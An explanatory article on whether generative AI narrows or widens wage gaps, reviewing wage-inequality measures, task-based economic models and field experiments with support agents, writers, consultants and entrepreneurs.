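# Does generative AI narrow or widen wage gaps between more and less skilled workers?

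## What wage gaps are and how technology moves them

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text, code or other material on request. Since late 2022, economists have run many experiments in which only some workers get such a tool. In a good number of them, the weakest workers improved the most, as novices did in a well-known study of customer support. The result is productivity compression, a narrowing of the difference in output between stronger and weaker workers.

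A narrower gap in output does not necessarily mean a narrower gap in pay. Some economists expect pay gaps to narrow too, while others expect AI to raise the incomes of the best experts and the owners of capital. They disagree partly because "wage gap" can refer to several quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

### Which gap?

A wage gap is the difference in pay between two groups, or between two points on the pay scale, usually given as a ratio. A common measure, the 90–10 ratio, divides the wage that 90 percent of workers earn less than by the wage that 10 percent earn less than. For the United States in 2025, the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* puts those wages at $64.52 and $14.56 an hour, a ratio of about 4.4.

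Some of that spread lies within occupations. Among American customer service representatives, according to O*NET's *National Wages 43-4051.00*, the 10th-percentile wage in 2025 was $15.27 an hour and the 90th-percentile wage was $30.57, a ratio of 2.0. For software developers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives $82,460 and $214,670 a year, a ratio of 2.6. The between-occupation gap, which is the difference in average pay from one job to another, is larger here than either within-occupation gap. The median developer earns about three times what the median customer service representative earns.

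Now take an invented economy with equal numbers of clerks and engineers. Half the people in each job are weak performers and half are strong. An AI tool arrives, and hourly wages change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weak clerks | $15 | $16 |
| Strong clerks | $30 | $24 |
| Weak engineers | $40 | $64 |
| Strong engineers | $80 | $96 |
| 90–10 ratio within each job | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average engineer's wage ÷ average clerk's wage | 2.7 | 4.0 |
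| 90–10 ratio for everyone | 5.3 | 6.0 |

The wage gap narrowed among the clerks and among the engineers, because weaker performers in each job gained more than their stronger colleagues. But the tool was worth far more to engineering than to clerical work, so inequality rose across the economy as a whole. Gaps could just as well widen within jobs while narrowing overall. Experiments on a single occupation can't distinguish between these cases.

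Wage gaps can also be measured by education. In the third quarter of 2026, median weekly earnings for full-time workers aged 25 and over were $993 for high school graduates and $1,752 for people with at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings*. The median for degree holders was 76 percent higher, a difference economists call the college wage premium. Earnings also vary a lot within each group. In the second quarter, the best-paid tenth of high school graduates earned $1,959 or more a week, which is above the median for degree holders, according to the bureau's *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment*.

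The last gap is between people who live on wages and people who live on profits, interest and rent. If the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) falls, owners pull ahead even when every wage gap is shrinking. The 90–10 ratio does not capture this gap or the wages of the very highest earners. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that wages of the top 1 percent rose 182 percent from 1979 to 2023, roughly three times the growth at the 90th percentile.

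### The race between education and technology

In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025), a talk to central bankers, the Harvard labour economist Lawrence Katz says that American wage inequality rose substantially from 1980 to around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since, though it remains high by historical standards. The Economic Policy Institute's wage series implies a 90–10 ratio of about 3.5 in 1979, 4.8 in 2015 and 4.4 in 2025.

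The standard explanation for the rise is skill-biased technical change, meaning technical progress that raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. Computers took over routine clerical and production work and made analysts, managers and engineers more valuable. The college premium also depends on how many educated workers schools and universities supply. Economists describe this as a race between technology and education, in which the premium rises when relative demand for educated workers grows faster than their relative supply and falls when supply grows faster.

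The model behind the metaphor treats the economy as a machine with two inputs, college and non-college labour, which can partly replace each other. If employers pay each group what an extra worker adds, then:

log (college wage ÷ non-college wage) = D − (1/σ) × log (college workers ÷ non-college workers)

D stands for relative demand, which skill-biased technical change raises. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can swap one group for the other. If σ is 2, a 10 percent rise in the relative number of graduates lowers their relative wage by about 5 percent, unless D rises enough to cancel the drop.

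Katz attributes what went wrong after 1980 largely to slower growth in the supply of skilled workers. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling at age 30 than those born in 1876, a gain of almost 0.8 years per decade. For the cohorts born from 1951 to 1993, the gain was 0.27 years per decade. According to Katz's slides for the talk, slower growth in supply accounts for three quarters of the change in the race between 1939–79 and the decades after 1980, and faster growth in demand accounts for the other quarter.

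This model works well for the twentieth century and less well for the present one. Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023, and the model predicts a higher college premium in the 2020s than the actual one. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025) reports similar findings from the San Francisco Fed. College graduates earned 39 percent more than high school graduates in 1980, 79 percent more in 2000, and slightly less than that in 2023. The premium keeps rising until 2015 in Katz's series, so the plateau starts later there, but in both series it starts before ChatGPT's release. Leila Bengali, one of the Fed economists, warns against attributing the plateau to AI.

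*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* offers one explanation for why a technology would stop favouring graduates. Skilled workers learn new technologies faster, so a burst of invention raises their pay, but as each technology ages it becomes standardised and other workers learn it too. If this is right, whether AI favours skilled workers may depend on how long it has been in use.

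The narrowing since 2015 is also a poor guide to what AI does. Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, find that the fall in earnings inequality from 2014 to 2024 undid around 40 percent of the rise from 1982 to 2014. In the large employer survey they use, which runs to 2022, almost all of the decline came from rising pay in low-wage occupations. Inequality did not fall among people doing the same job in the same workplace, which is where the AI experiments find compression. Roh and Wilmers add that the decline predates any meaningful effect of large language models. The usual explanation is that a tight labour market made employers compete for low-paid staff, and higher minimum wages also helped.

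Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, finds that low-paid workers still had most of their post-pandemic gains in November 2025. The gains had stopped growing, though. Real wages at the 10th percentile fell 0.3 percent in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, dates the turn to 2023, but measures weekly earnings, which also depend on hours worked.

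### What technology does to tasks

In the two-input model, technology always makes workers more productive and never takes over their work. For this reason, many economists now start from tasks. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which needs design, chip-making, assembly, quality control, marketing and delivery. Employers assign each task to some kind of worker or to a machine, and wages depend on which tasks are left for each kind of worker.

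In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish three ways technology can change a task. In their model, a worker's output on a task depends on the time spent on it, how productive people in general are at it, and how well the worker's skills match its requirements.

- Augmentation makes people more productive at a task they still do. A support agent's software pulls up the customer's record at once, and every agent handles more calls.
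- Automation does the task in place of a person. A chatbot resets passwords and no agent sees the request.
- Simplification lowers the skill a person needs. The software suggests the fix that a ten-year veteran would have known, so a beginner can give it too.

A single AI product can automate, augment and simplify tasks, and each has a different effect on pay. Simplification narrows the gap in output between workers because it helps novices with problems that experienced workers could already solve. Althoff and Reichardt added it to the usual pair, automation and augmentation, because experiments kept finding larger gains for less skilled workers. Simplification may also let more people compete for the job, which could hurt the pay of those already in it.

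Acemoglu and colleagues warn that augmentation isn't always safe for workers. Suppose a tool doubles the number of pages a translator can finish in an hour, but customers want only a fifth more pages. Employers now need 60 percent of the hours they needed before, and translators' wages can fall even though each translator is twice as productive. In their framework, the creation of new tasks for people is what reliably raises wages.

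They also test the framework on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. Losing 10 percent of its tasks to automation went with a 12 percent fall in a group's wages relative to other groups, and gaining 10 percent in new tasks went with a relative rise of 8.5 percent. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in pay between groups. Measures of the older kind of skill bias, in which technology only raises productivity, explain no more than a few percentage points. These are correlations across groups and leave out knock-on effects. Still, they suggest that much of what economists used to call skill bias was machines taking over the work of less educated people. Katz himself now says that tasks should be added to the race model.

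### From experiments to equality

GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes how hopes for equality grew out of the experiments. Several studies had found the largest gains among the least skilled lawyers, programmers, consultants and support agents, and the MIT economist David Autor, among others, took this as a sign that AI could help rebuild middle-class pay. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

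1. AI raises the output of weaker workers more than that of stronger workers in the same job.
2. This holds for the tools people use now, and for the work that matters to employers, as well as for early chatbots and short exercises.
3. Pay follows output. Enough of the gain reaches workers as higher wages (economists call this share the pass-through), and it reaches the weaker ones.
4. Employers hire weaker workers and keep them on.
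5. Nothing larger outweighs all this: no widening between whole occupations, no AI that works without a person, no shift of income from wages to capital.

Therefore wage gaps shrink.

The experiments directly test only the opening premise, and their results on it conflict. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies. AI narrowed differences in output in seven of them, including studies of legal work, coding and taxi driving, and widened them in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. Benzell and Myers also show why a result may not hold after the next model release.

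In a small version of Benzell and Myers's model, with made-up numbers, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of their two skill levels multiplied together. A strong worker has skill 9 at both tasks and a weak worker has skill 4 at both, so they produce 9 and 4. A tool can now do one of the tasks, and each worker uses it once it beats their own skill. When the tool reaches level 9, the weak worker produces 6 and the strong worker still produces 9, so the difference falls from 5 to 3. When it reaches level 36, they produce 12 and 18, and the difference rises to 6 because the strong worker's advantage at the remaining task multiplies a much bigger number. Benzell and Myers measure the gap as a difference. Measured as a ratio, it falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and then stays there, though it would rise again if the two tasks were harder to substitute for each other. If the stronger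 worker is worse than the weaker one at the task the tool does, the gap widens from the start.

Their model holds the job and the workforce fixed, as most experiments do, so it doesn't cover hiring or other occupations. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by Daron Acemoglu, examines the wider economy and finds that AI may increase inequality even when it makes low-skill workers more productive at some tasks, if it doesn't also create new tasks for them. Acemoglu also predicts a wider gap between capital and labour income, though he expects AI to raise inequality less than earlier automation did.

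One reason to expect narrower wage gaps rests on a broken premise, but gaps could still narrow if AI holds down the pay of well-paid people. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín find that the US college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to their abstract in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). If those figures are logarithms, as is usual in this literature, graduates' wage advantage fell from about 87 to 78 percent. Slower wage growth in occupations with high AI exposure, where language models could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, accounts for roughly 28 percent of the fall. The researchers call this pattern noncausal, and the blogger doubts that AI caused it.

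The OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?* covers 36 occupations in 19 countries from 2014 to 2018, before generative tools existed and when "AI" mostly meant systems for prediction and classification. An occupation's exposure to AI had no relation to its average wage growth, so there was no sign that AI changed wage gaps between occupations. There was a faint sign of narrowing within occupations. The 90–10 ratio, which compares wages near the top and bottom of an occupation, grew 1.5 percentage points less where exposure was higher by about the difference between sales workers and managers. Few firms used AI at the time, and the OECD does not claim that AI was the cause. It also notes that the gap within an occupation can narrow because the weakest performers, unable to adapt to the new tools, leave and are no longer counted.

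## Customer support: the weakest agents gain most

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from people who answer customers' questions by chat. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company while it gave some of them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 percent more. The most skilled agents gained almost nothing, and the quality of their work slipped a little. (Older accounts give the average as 14 percent, which was the estimate in the April 2023 draft.)

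The agents answered technical questions from owners of small American businesses, though 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and gave agents suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the agents saw this output, and they could edit or ignore it.

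### Measuring the effect

Agents on the same team got access to the assistant at different times because two trainers had to teach every agent in small online sessions and a limited budget capped how many agents could get access. The company did not assign access at random. On the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent by January 2021.

Economists can use this kind of staggered rollout to estimate an effect. Suppose an agent goes from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.5 after getting the tool, while agents still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The tool gets credit for 0.3, the part of the rise that the others did not share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do this for all agents at once:

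output = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + β × (1 with the tool, 0 without)

Their estimate of β is 0.30 problems an hour, compared with an average of 1.97 before access. The method compares agents with their own earlier performance, so the result can't come solely from weak agents leaving, as it can in pay data for a whole occupation.

The method assumes that agents with and without the tool would otherwise have followed the same path. This may not hold, because managers decided who got the tool and when, and they may have favoured stronger agents. Before getting the tool, agents who later received it solved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never did. To guard against favouritism, Brynjolfsson and colleagues redid the estimate using the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access, and the effect rose to 0.55. A pilot with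 about 50 randomly assigned agents gave similar results to the main study, although the records of its control group are missing.

Most of the improvement was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

To measure skill, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents each month on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. They averaged these ranks over three months and split agents into fifths by their average just before they got the AI tool. With the tool, the bottom fifth solved 0.5 more problems an hour, a gain of 36 percent. The top fifth showed no clear change in output, and its share of problems solved and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

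Newer agents also gained more than experienced ones of similar skill. With the tool, agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job did not improve. Beginners who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months. Other beginners took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

A smaller experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, covering 138 agents, supports the same conclusion. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22 percent faster, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Zhang and Narayandas estimate that the suggestions would cut a brand-new agent's response time by 70 percent, and that having them was equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

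### How good habits spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed the habits of the best agents on to everyone else. Much of what a good agent knows is hard to write down, such as when to ask one more question before offering a fix. But the company had records of its agents' chats. The assistant's developer trained the model on these, with labels for how long each chat took and whether the agent solved the problem, and gave extra weight to the chats of top performers. The model then suggested similar replies to everyone. Weak agents saw approaches they might not have thought of, while top agents mostly saw what they already did. Top agents may also have accepted mediocre suggestions because that was quicker than writing something better.

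If this is right, agents who follow more of the suggestions should gain more, and they did. Output rose 10 percent for the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and close to 25 percent for the fifth who followed the most. This is weak evidence on its own, since the agents who followed the most suggestions may have differed in other ways or had the most to gain.

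System outages are a better test of whether agents learned from the assistant or only copied its suggestions. During outages, agents still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they first used it. The improvement was small when an outage came a month after adoption and larger after three months, which suggests learning. It appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

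Weak agents also began to write more like strong ones. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a fair amount, given that a strong agent's own messages from before and after adopting AI scored only 0.67 when compared with each other.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. It shortened chats by about 10 percent for payroll and account questions, which made up half of all chats, by 14 percent for much less common topics, and by 11 percent for the rarest tenth. Agents already knew how to handle the common questions, and the model had few examples of the rarest ones. This pattern could mean that the assistant spread good habits among agents or, more simply, that it was good at finding the right help page. Both probably played a part.

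*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) separates deciding what to do from carrying it out, and sets out conditions under which an AI assistant narrows the gap. In one case, two workers decide equally well, and better than the AI, but one is worse at carrying out decisions. If the AI is sufficiently better than that worker at carrying them out, giving it to both workers brings their chances of success closer together. Equal judgment is a strong assumption for support work, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe top agents as better at diagnosing problems.

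### The Alibaba trial

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger randomized experiment with 5,940 agents who handled refunds, returns and deliveries on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. In January 2024 Alibaba gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents usually had two or three chats open at once, and chats averaged under eight minutes.

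The average effects were small. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but whole chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem, perhaps because Alibaba did not change its rules on what agents could offer.

These averages conceal large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial:

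| Earlier ratings | Share of chats using AI suggestions | Effect of access on chat length | Effect on rating | Effect on share of customers returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | no clear effect |
| Second | 25% | no clear effect | +0.19 | no clear effect |
| Middle | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | no clear effect |
| Fourth | 18% | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
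| Highest fifth | 18% | no clear effect | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

The weakest agents used the AI assistant most and gained most. The best agents did worse with it, and more of their customers had to contact support again. Among agents with the assistant, the ratings gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank from 1.8 points to 0.9.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the way top agents handled several chats at once. When top agents used it, they spent more time away in other chats, and about half the time they left to start on another customer's problem. The estimated increase in time away is 27 percent for an agent who goes from never using the assistant to always using it, but it is only borderline significant. Top agents also took longer to reply in the later stages of a chat, and more of their customers returned within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues found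 little support for other explanations. Top agents did not seem to get worse suggestions than weak agents, rely on suggestions more or spend longer considering them. Top agents with the tool also had no more chats open than those without it.

### How much of the narrowing is real?

Sorting workers by past performance can make a gap seem to narrow when nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. An agent's average rating over a few weeks depends on luck as well as skill. The bottom fifth includes some agents who happened to get a run of angry customers, and their ratings will recover with or without AI. Ratings in the top fifth will tend to slip for the same reason.

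Customers gave about 217,000 ratings in the four weeks before Alibaba's trial, or roughly 37 per agent. Individual ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically shift an agent's average by about 0.3 points.

Random assignment can solve this problem if researchers compare weak agents who got the tool with weak agents who didn't, since both groups will rebound. But Ni and colleagues list no terms in their regression that would let each fifth of agents follow its own path over time. Without such terms, the regression compares weak agents who have the tool with all control agents, who show no rebound as a group. The estimated effect on the bottom fifth is 0.81 points, almost the same as the 0.80-point rise in the raw ratings of bottom-fifth agents with the tool, which is consistent with no rebound having been subtracted. If weak agents in the control group also recovered, the assistant's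 true effect on ratings is smaller, possibly much smaller.

The figures for chat length and returning customers are more reliable, because Ni and colleagues did not use them to sort agents. They still show weaker agents gaining more, but the effects are modest.

The software company study is less vulnerable to regression to the mean. Its skill score combines three measures over three months, which averages out some of the luck. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also plotted the output of the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents around the date they got access. The top third kept improving, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered its output. Some of the bottom third's gain could still be a rebound from bad luck, since both a rebound and the tool would raise weak agents' output. The results by time in the job are more reassuring, because luck doesn't affect how long someone has worked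 there.

Top agents may also have had little room to improve on the measures used. Alibaba's top fifth already averaged 4.0 out of 5. Speed gains were limited too, because waiting for customers to reply took up 261 of the 466 seconds in an average Alibaba chat, and the assistant did not measurably shorten that wait. These limits could hide some benefit to top agents and so exaggerate the narrowing, but they don't explain why top agents got worse.

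The range of skill in these studies is also narrow. Everyone in the Alibaba trial had been in the job for less than a year, so even the top fifth were beginners. Since each study covers a single job, neither is evidence about gaps between occupations.

Support work may also suit these tools unusually well, because the same problems recur and companies record how agents solved them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds the most consistent gains on structured tasks. On ambiguous tasks, the gap between stronger and weaker workers sometimes persists or widens.

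### Who gets paid for the expertise?

If the assistant works by spreading good habits, top agents are in effect training their colleagues, and the software company's pay scheme did not obviously reward them for it. Agents generally earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. A top agent could earn a bonus for solving a customer's problem, but not for later chats in which the model suggested the same solution to another agent.

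Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that Taobao paid its chat workers per chat, multiplied by a bonus for quality. If the agents in the January trial were paid in a similar way, a drop in ratings could have cut the top agents' pay. Neither study of the assistants has data on individual agents' earnings, so how the gains were shared is unknown.

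Top agents at the software company followed more suggestions over time, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. Employers also have reason to worry about this, because if top agents stop coming up with better answers, future models will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the model during their study, but they suggest that firms may need to pay people for contributing to its training. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

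### Tools that answer customers themselves

Both assistants are old for the field. The software company introduced its tool two years before ChatGPT came out, and the Alibaba trial ended in February 2024. In both cases a human agent decided what to send to the customer, whereas newer systems answer many customers without one.

In August 2024, Alibaba tested a system of this kind in an experiment with 647 workers. The AI handled standard requests, and workers supervised it and took over when necessary. Wang and colleagues found that chats became shorter, but customers gave lower ratings to the ones the AI could handle. Workers who stepped in preserved quality when the AI had hit a technical limit, but were less successful when the customer was already frustrated. At the time, fewer than 10 percent of chats were standard enough for the AI. Workers handled the rest themselves, and they switched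 away from those chats less often than workers without the system did.

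## Writing, consulting and business problems: who gains on professional tasks

Support agents answer similar questions repeatedly, so software can pass on answers that worked before. Marketers, consultants and managers do more varied work, most of which has no archive of solved cases. Several trials of professional work still found the largest gains among weaker performers, while in others the strongest people gained most. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the AI supplies a good answer or leaves the user to judge a doubtful one.

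### Writing with ChatGPT

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited college-educated professionals online and paid them to write, all within three months of ChatGPT's release. Their March 2023 draft covers 444 people, but the figures below come from a later version that covers 453.

The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled their own work, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and could use it on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to go through a sign-up. Three professionals from the same occupation, who did not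 know which group a writer was in, graded each piece from 1 to 7, and participants earned more money for better grades.

On the second task, people with ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average and earned an average grade of 4.5, compared with 27 minutes and 3.8 for those without it. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points, while people who had done well kept their high grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality but not in speed.

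Noy and Zhang also checked how well participants' grades on the first task predicted their grades on the second. The correlation was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group with it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Luck on the first task can't explain the difference, because it affected both groups equally.

The gap narrowed because most people let ChatGPT do the writing. A third of those in the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first output unedited. About half said they edited it, but most of these spent no more than two minutes on the text after pasting it in. The editing did not raise grades, since ChatGPT users scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output, which the graders also marked. In effect, the graders were mostly marking ChatGPT's writing in this group, so people's own writing ability affected grades less than in the other group.

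In their draft, Noy and Zhang found that people whose writing was weak relative to their other skills gained about as much as everyone else, though one might expect people with good ideas and poor prose to gain the most.

The tasks suited ChatGPT well because they required clear, fairly generic writing from short instructions, and did not require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

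### Consultants and the jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied 758 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which hires about 1 percent of applicants. They tested AI on tasks it does well and tasks it does badly. They call the boundary between the two a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

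Every consultant first did a practice task without AI, which measured their starting skill. Dell'Acqua and colleagues then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short training session. About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, a job split into 18 tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The others solved a business case.

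On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of the tasks than consultants without AI, worked about 25 percent faster, and received scores about 32 percent higher from human graders. Consultants who had ranked in the bottom half on the practice task improved by 43 percent, and those in the top half by 17 percent.

Those last two figures, which people usually cite as evidence of narrowing, are weaker than they look. They measure consultants against their own scores on the practice task, which was about a new drink, and not against similar consultants who had no AI. Regression to the mean therefore inflates the 43 percent and depresses the 17 percent, the same problem as with the Alibaba ratings.

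The overall spread of scores did not clearly shrink either. In the version published in 2026, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 0.45 for consultants without AI, 0.61 for those with GPT-4 and 0.52 for those who also had training. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* describes a dramatic fall in variance, but BCG used grades assigned by GPT-4 to compare the practice task with the main one.

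Both accounts may be true, because the old gap between strong and weak consultants could have closed while a new one opened between people who used GPT-4 differently. BCG reported that consultants who changed GPT-4's draft more tended to get lower grades. Each 10 percent difference from the draft went with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking.

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

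For the business case, consultants used a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell a fictitious clothing company which of its three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong on a first attempt.

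Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6 percent did, and with GPT-4 plus training, 60 percent did. The training included a warning that GPT-4 could fail at this sort of reasoning. BCG suspects the training made people overconfident, although the difference between the two AI groups is borderline significant.

GPT-4 also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation out of ten for coherence and persuasiveness. Among recommendations that named the wrong brand, those from consultants with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those from consultants without it. A manager who read only the final memo would have found the mistake harder to spot.

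Performance seems to have fallen most among weaker consultants. BCG reports a 17 percent drop among top performers and says the effect tended to be larger for people with lower starting skill, though it gives no figure for them. If so, the same tool in the same firm narrowed the gap on one task and widened it on another. But the evidence for widening comes from a single case, which the researchers designed to lead the AI to a wrong answer.

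### People with different levels of education

All the BCG consultants and all the professionals in Noy and Zhang's trial had at least an undergraduate degree, so it is hard to draw conclusions from either study about the college wage premium. A trial within a firm compares people whom an employer has already selected for the same job. The few employees with less schooling probably got in because they were unusually able, so the education gap is smaller inside the firm than outside it. AI could bring every consultant up to the same standard without helping people who could never have become consultants.

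Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran their trial outside firms. Between September and November 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The more educated group had completed more than half of a degree after high school, while the less educated group had finished high school but had either completed less than half of a further degree or not started one.

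Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. The email described a problem and came with a short report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and could earn up to about $18 for a good answer. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded.

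| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the root cause without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |

The scores are in standard deviations, with the average for less educated people without AI set to zero. If scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.548 would mean the average person in the more educated group scored higher than about 71 percent of the less educated group. A gap of 0.139 would lower that to about 56 percent (50 percent would mean no gap). Less educated people with AI scored much higher than more educated people without it.

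The result holds up well against the obvious objections. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and might have favoured another AI's prose, but its scores correlated at above 0.9 with those of two economics students who graded a tenth of the answers by hand. Few people got close to full marks, so the gap did not close merely because everyone reached the maximum score. About 13 percent of the people without the assistant probably used another AI against the rules, which would make the measured benefit too small.

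A small gap may have remained because of how the two groups used the AI. In the chat logs, people in both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 60 percent of the task. But more educated people gave more detailed instructions and were more likely to combine the AI's text with their own. Less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to paste it in whole.

### What remained without the AI

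After submitting their replies, all participants were asked, without AI, to explain the root cause as if the boss had asked them in person and then to answer two multiple-choice questions. The education gap on these questions was 0.300 standard deviations among people who had never had the assistant and 0.200 among those who had just used it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Less educated people who had used the AI scored 0.171 higher than those who had not, so they had taken in some of what it wrote. Time spent on the task seems to have mattered. Among people who asked the AI for a lot of help, those who took longer than the median scored 0.73 on the later questions, compared with 0.07 for those who were quicker, though the two groups had done about equally well on the original task. But Cruces and colleagues did not assign people to work slowly, so the slower ones may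 have been more conscientious to begin with.

If employers judge people by the work they hand in, AI could make a degree much less of an advantage. AI would help less in a job interview or a meeting, where people have to explain their reasoning without it.

A trial of a single type of task can't show how AI affects education gaps in general. Cruces and colleagues chose a task that more educated people do better, because otherwise there would have been no gap to narrow. They mention an unpublished British study by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia in which more educated people did no better than less educated people when neither used AI. Everyone in the Argentine trial's AI group also had the same assistant and a tutorial, whereas at work, more educated people use AI more.

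### When stronger users gain more

In Kenya, an AI business adviser helped the entrepreneurs who were already doing well. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 entrepreneurs and gave a random selection of them an adviser built on GPT-4. The five-month trial measured revenue and profit, which are much closer to income than a grade is.

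Otis and colleagues found no detectable effect on average. But the AI assistant caused owners whose businesses had been performing poorly to do nearly 10 percent worse, while those whose businesses had been performing well may have done over 15 percent better, though this second estimate is less certain.

The low performers asked questions and got advice that were no worse than the high performers', but they acted on different suggestions. Suppose the assistant suggests that a café owner cut prices, advertise, extend the menu or open earlier. Each idea is sensible for some cafés. An owner who knows the business can pick the one that suits it, while a struggling owner may cut prices and lose money on every cup.

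Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, looked at what makes someone good at using AI. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. On the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the others 48 percent.

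Students who were better at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained significantly more from ChatGPT, while students with higher grades or more prior knowledge did not. Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had these skills.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Anand and Idan write in one place that students rated their own skill with AI, but elsewhere that they inferred it from behaviour. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the students who took the exam may not have been comparable across the two groups. The exam also measured what students had learned, not what they could produce at work with AI.

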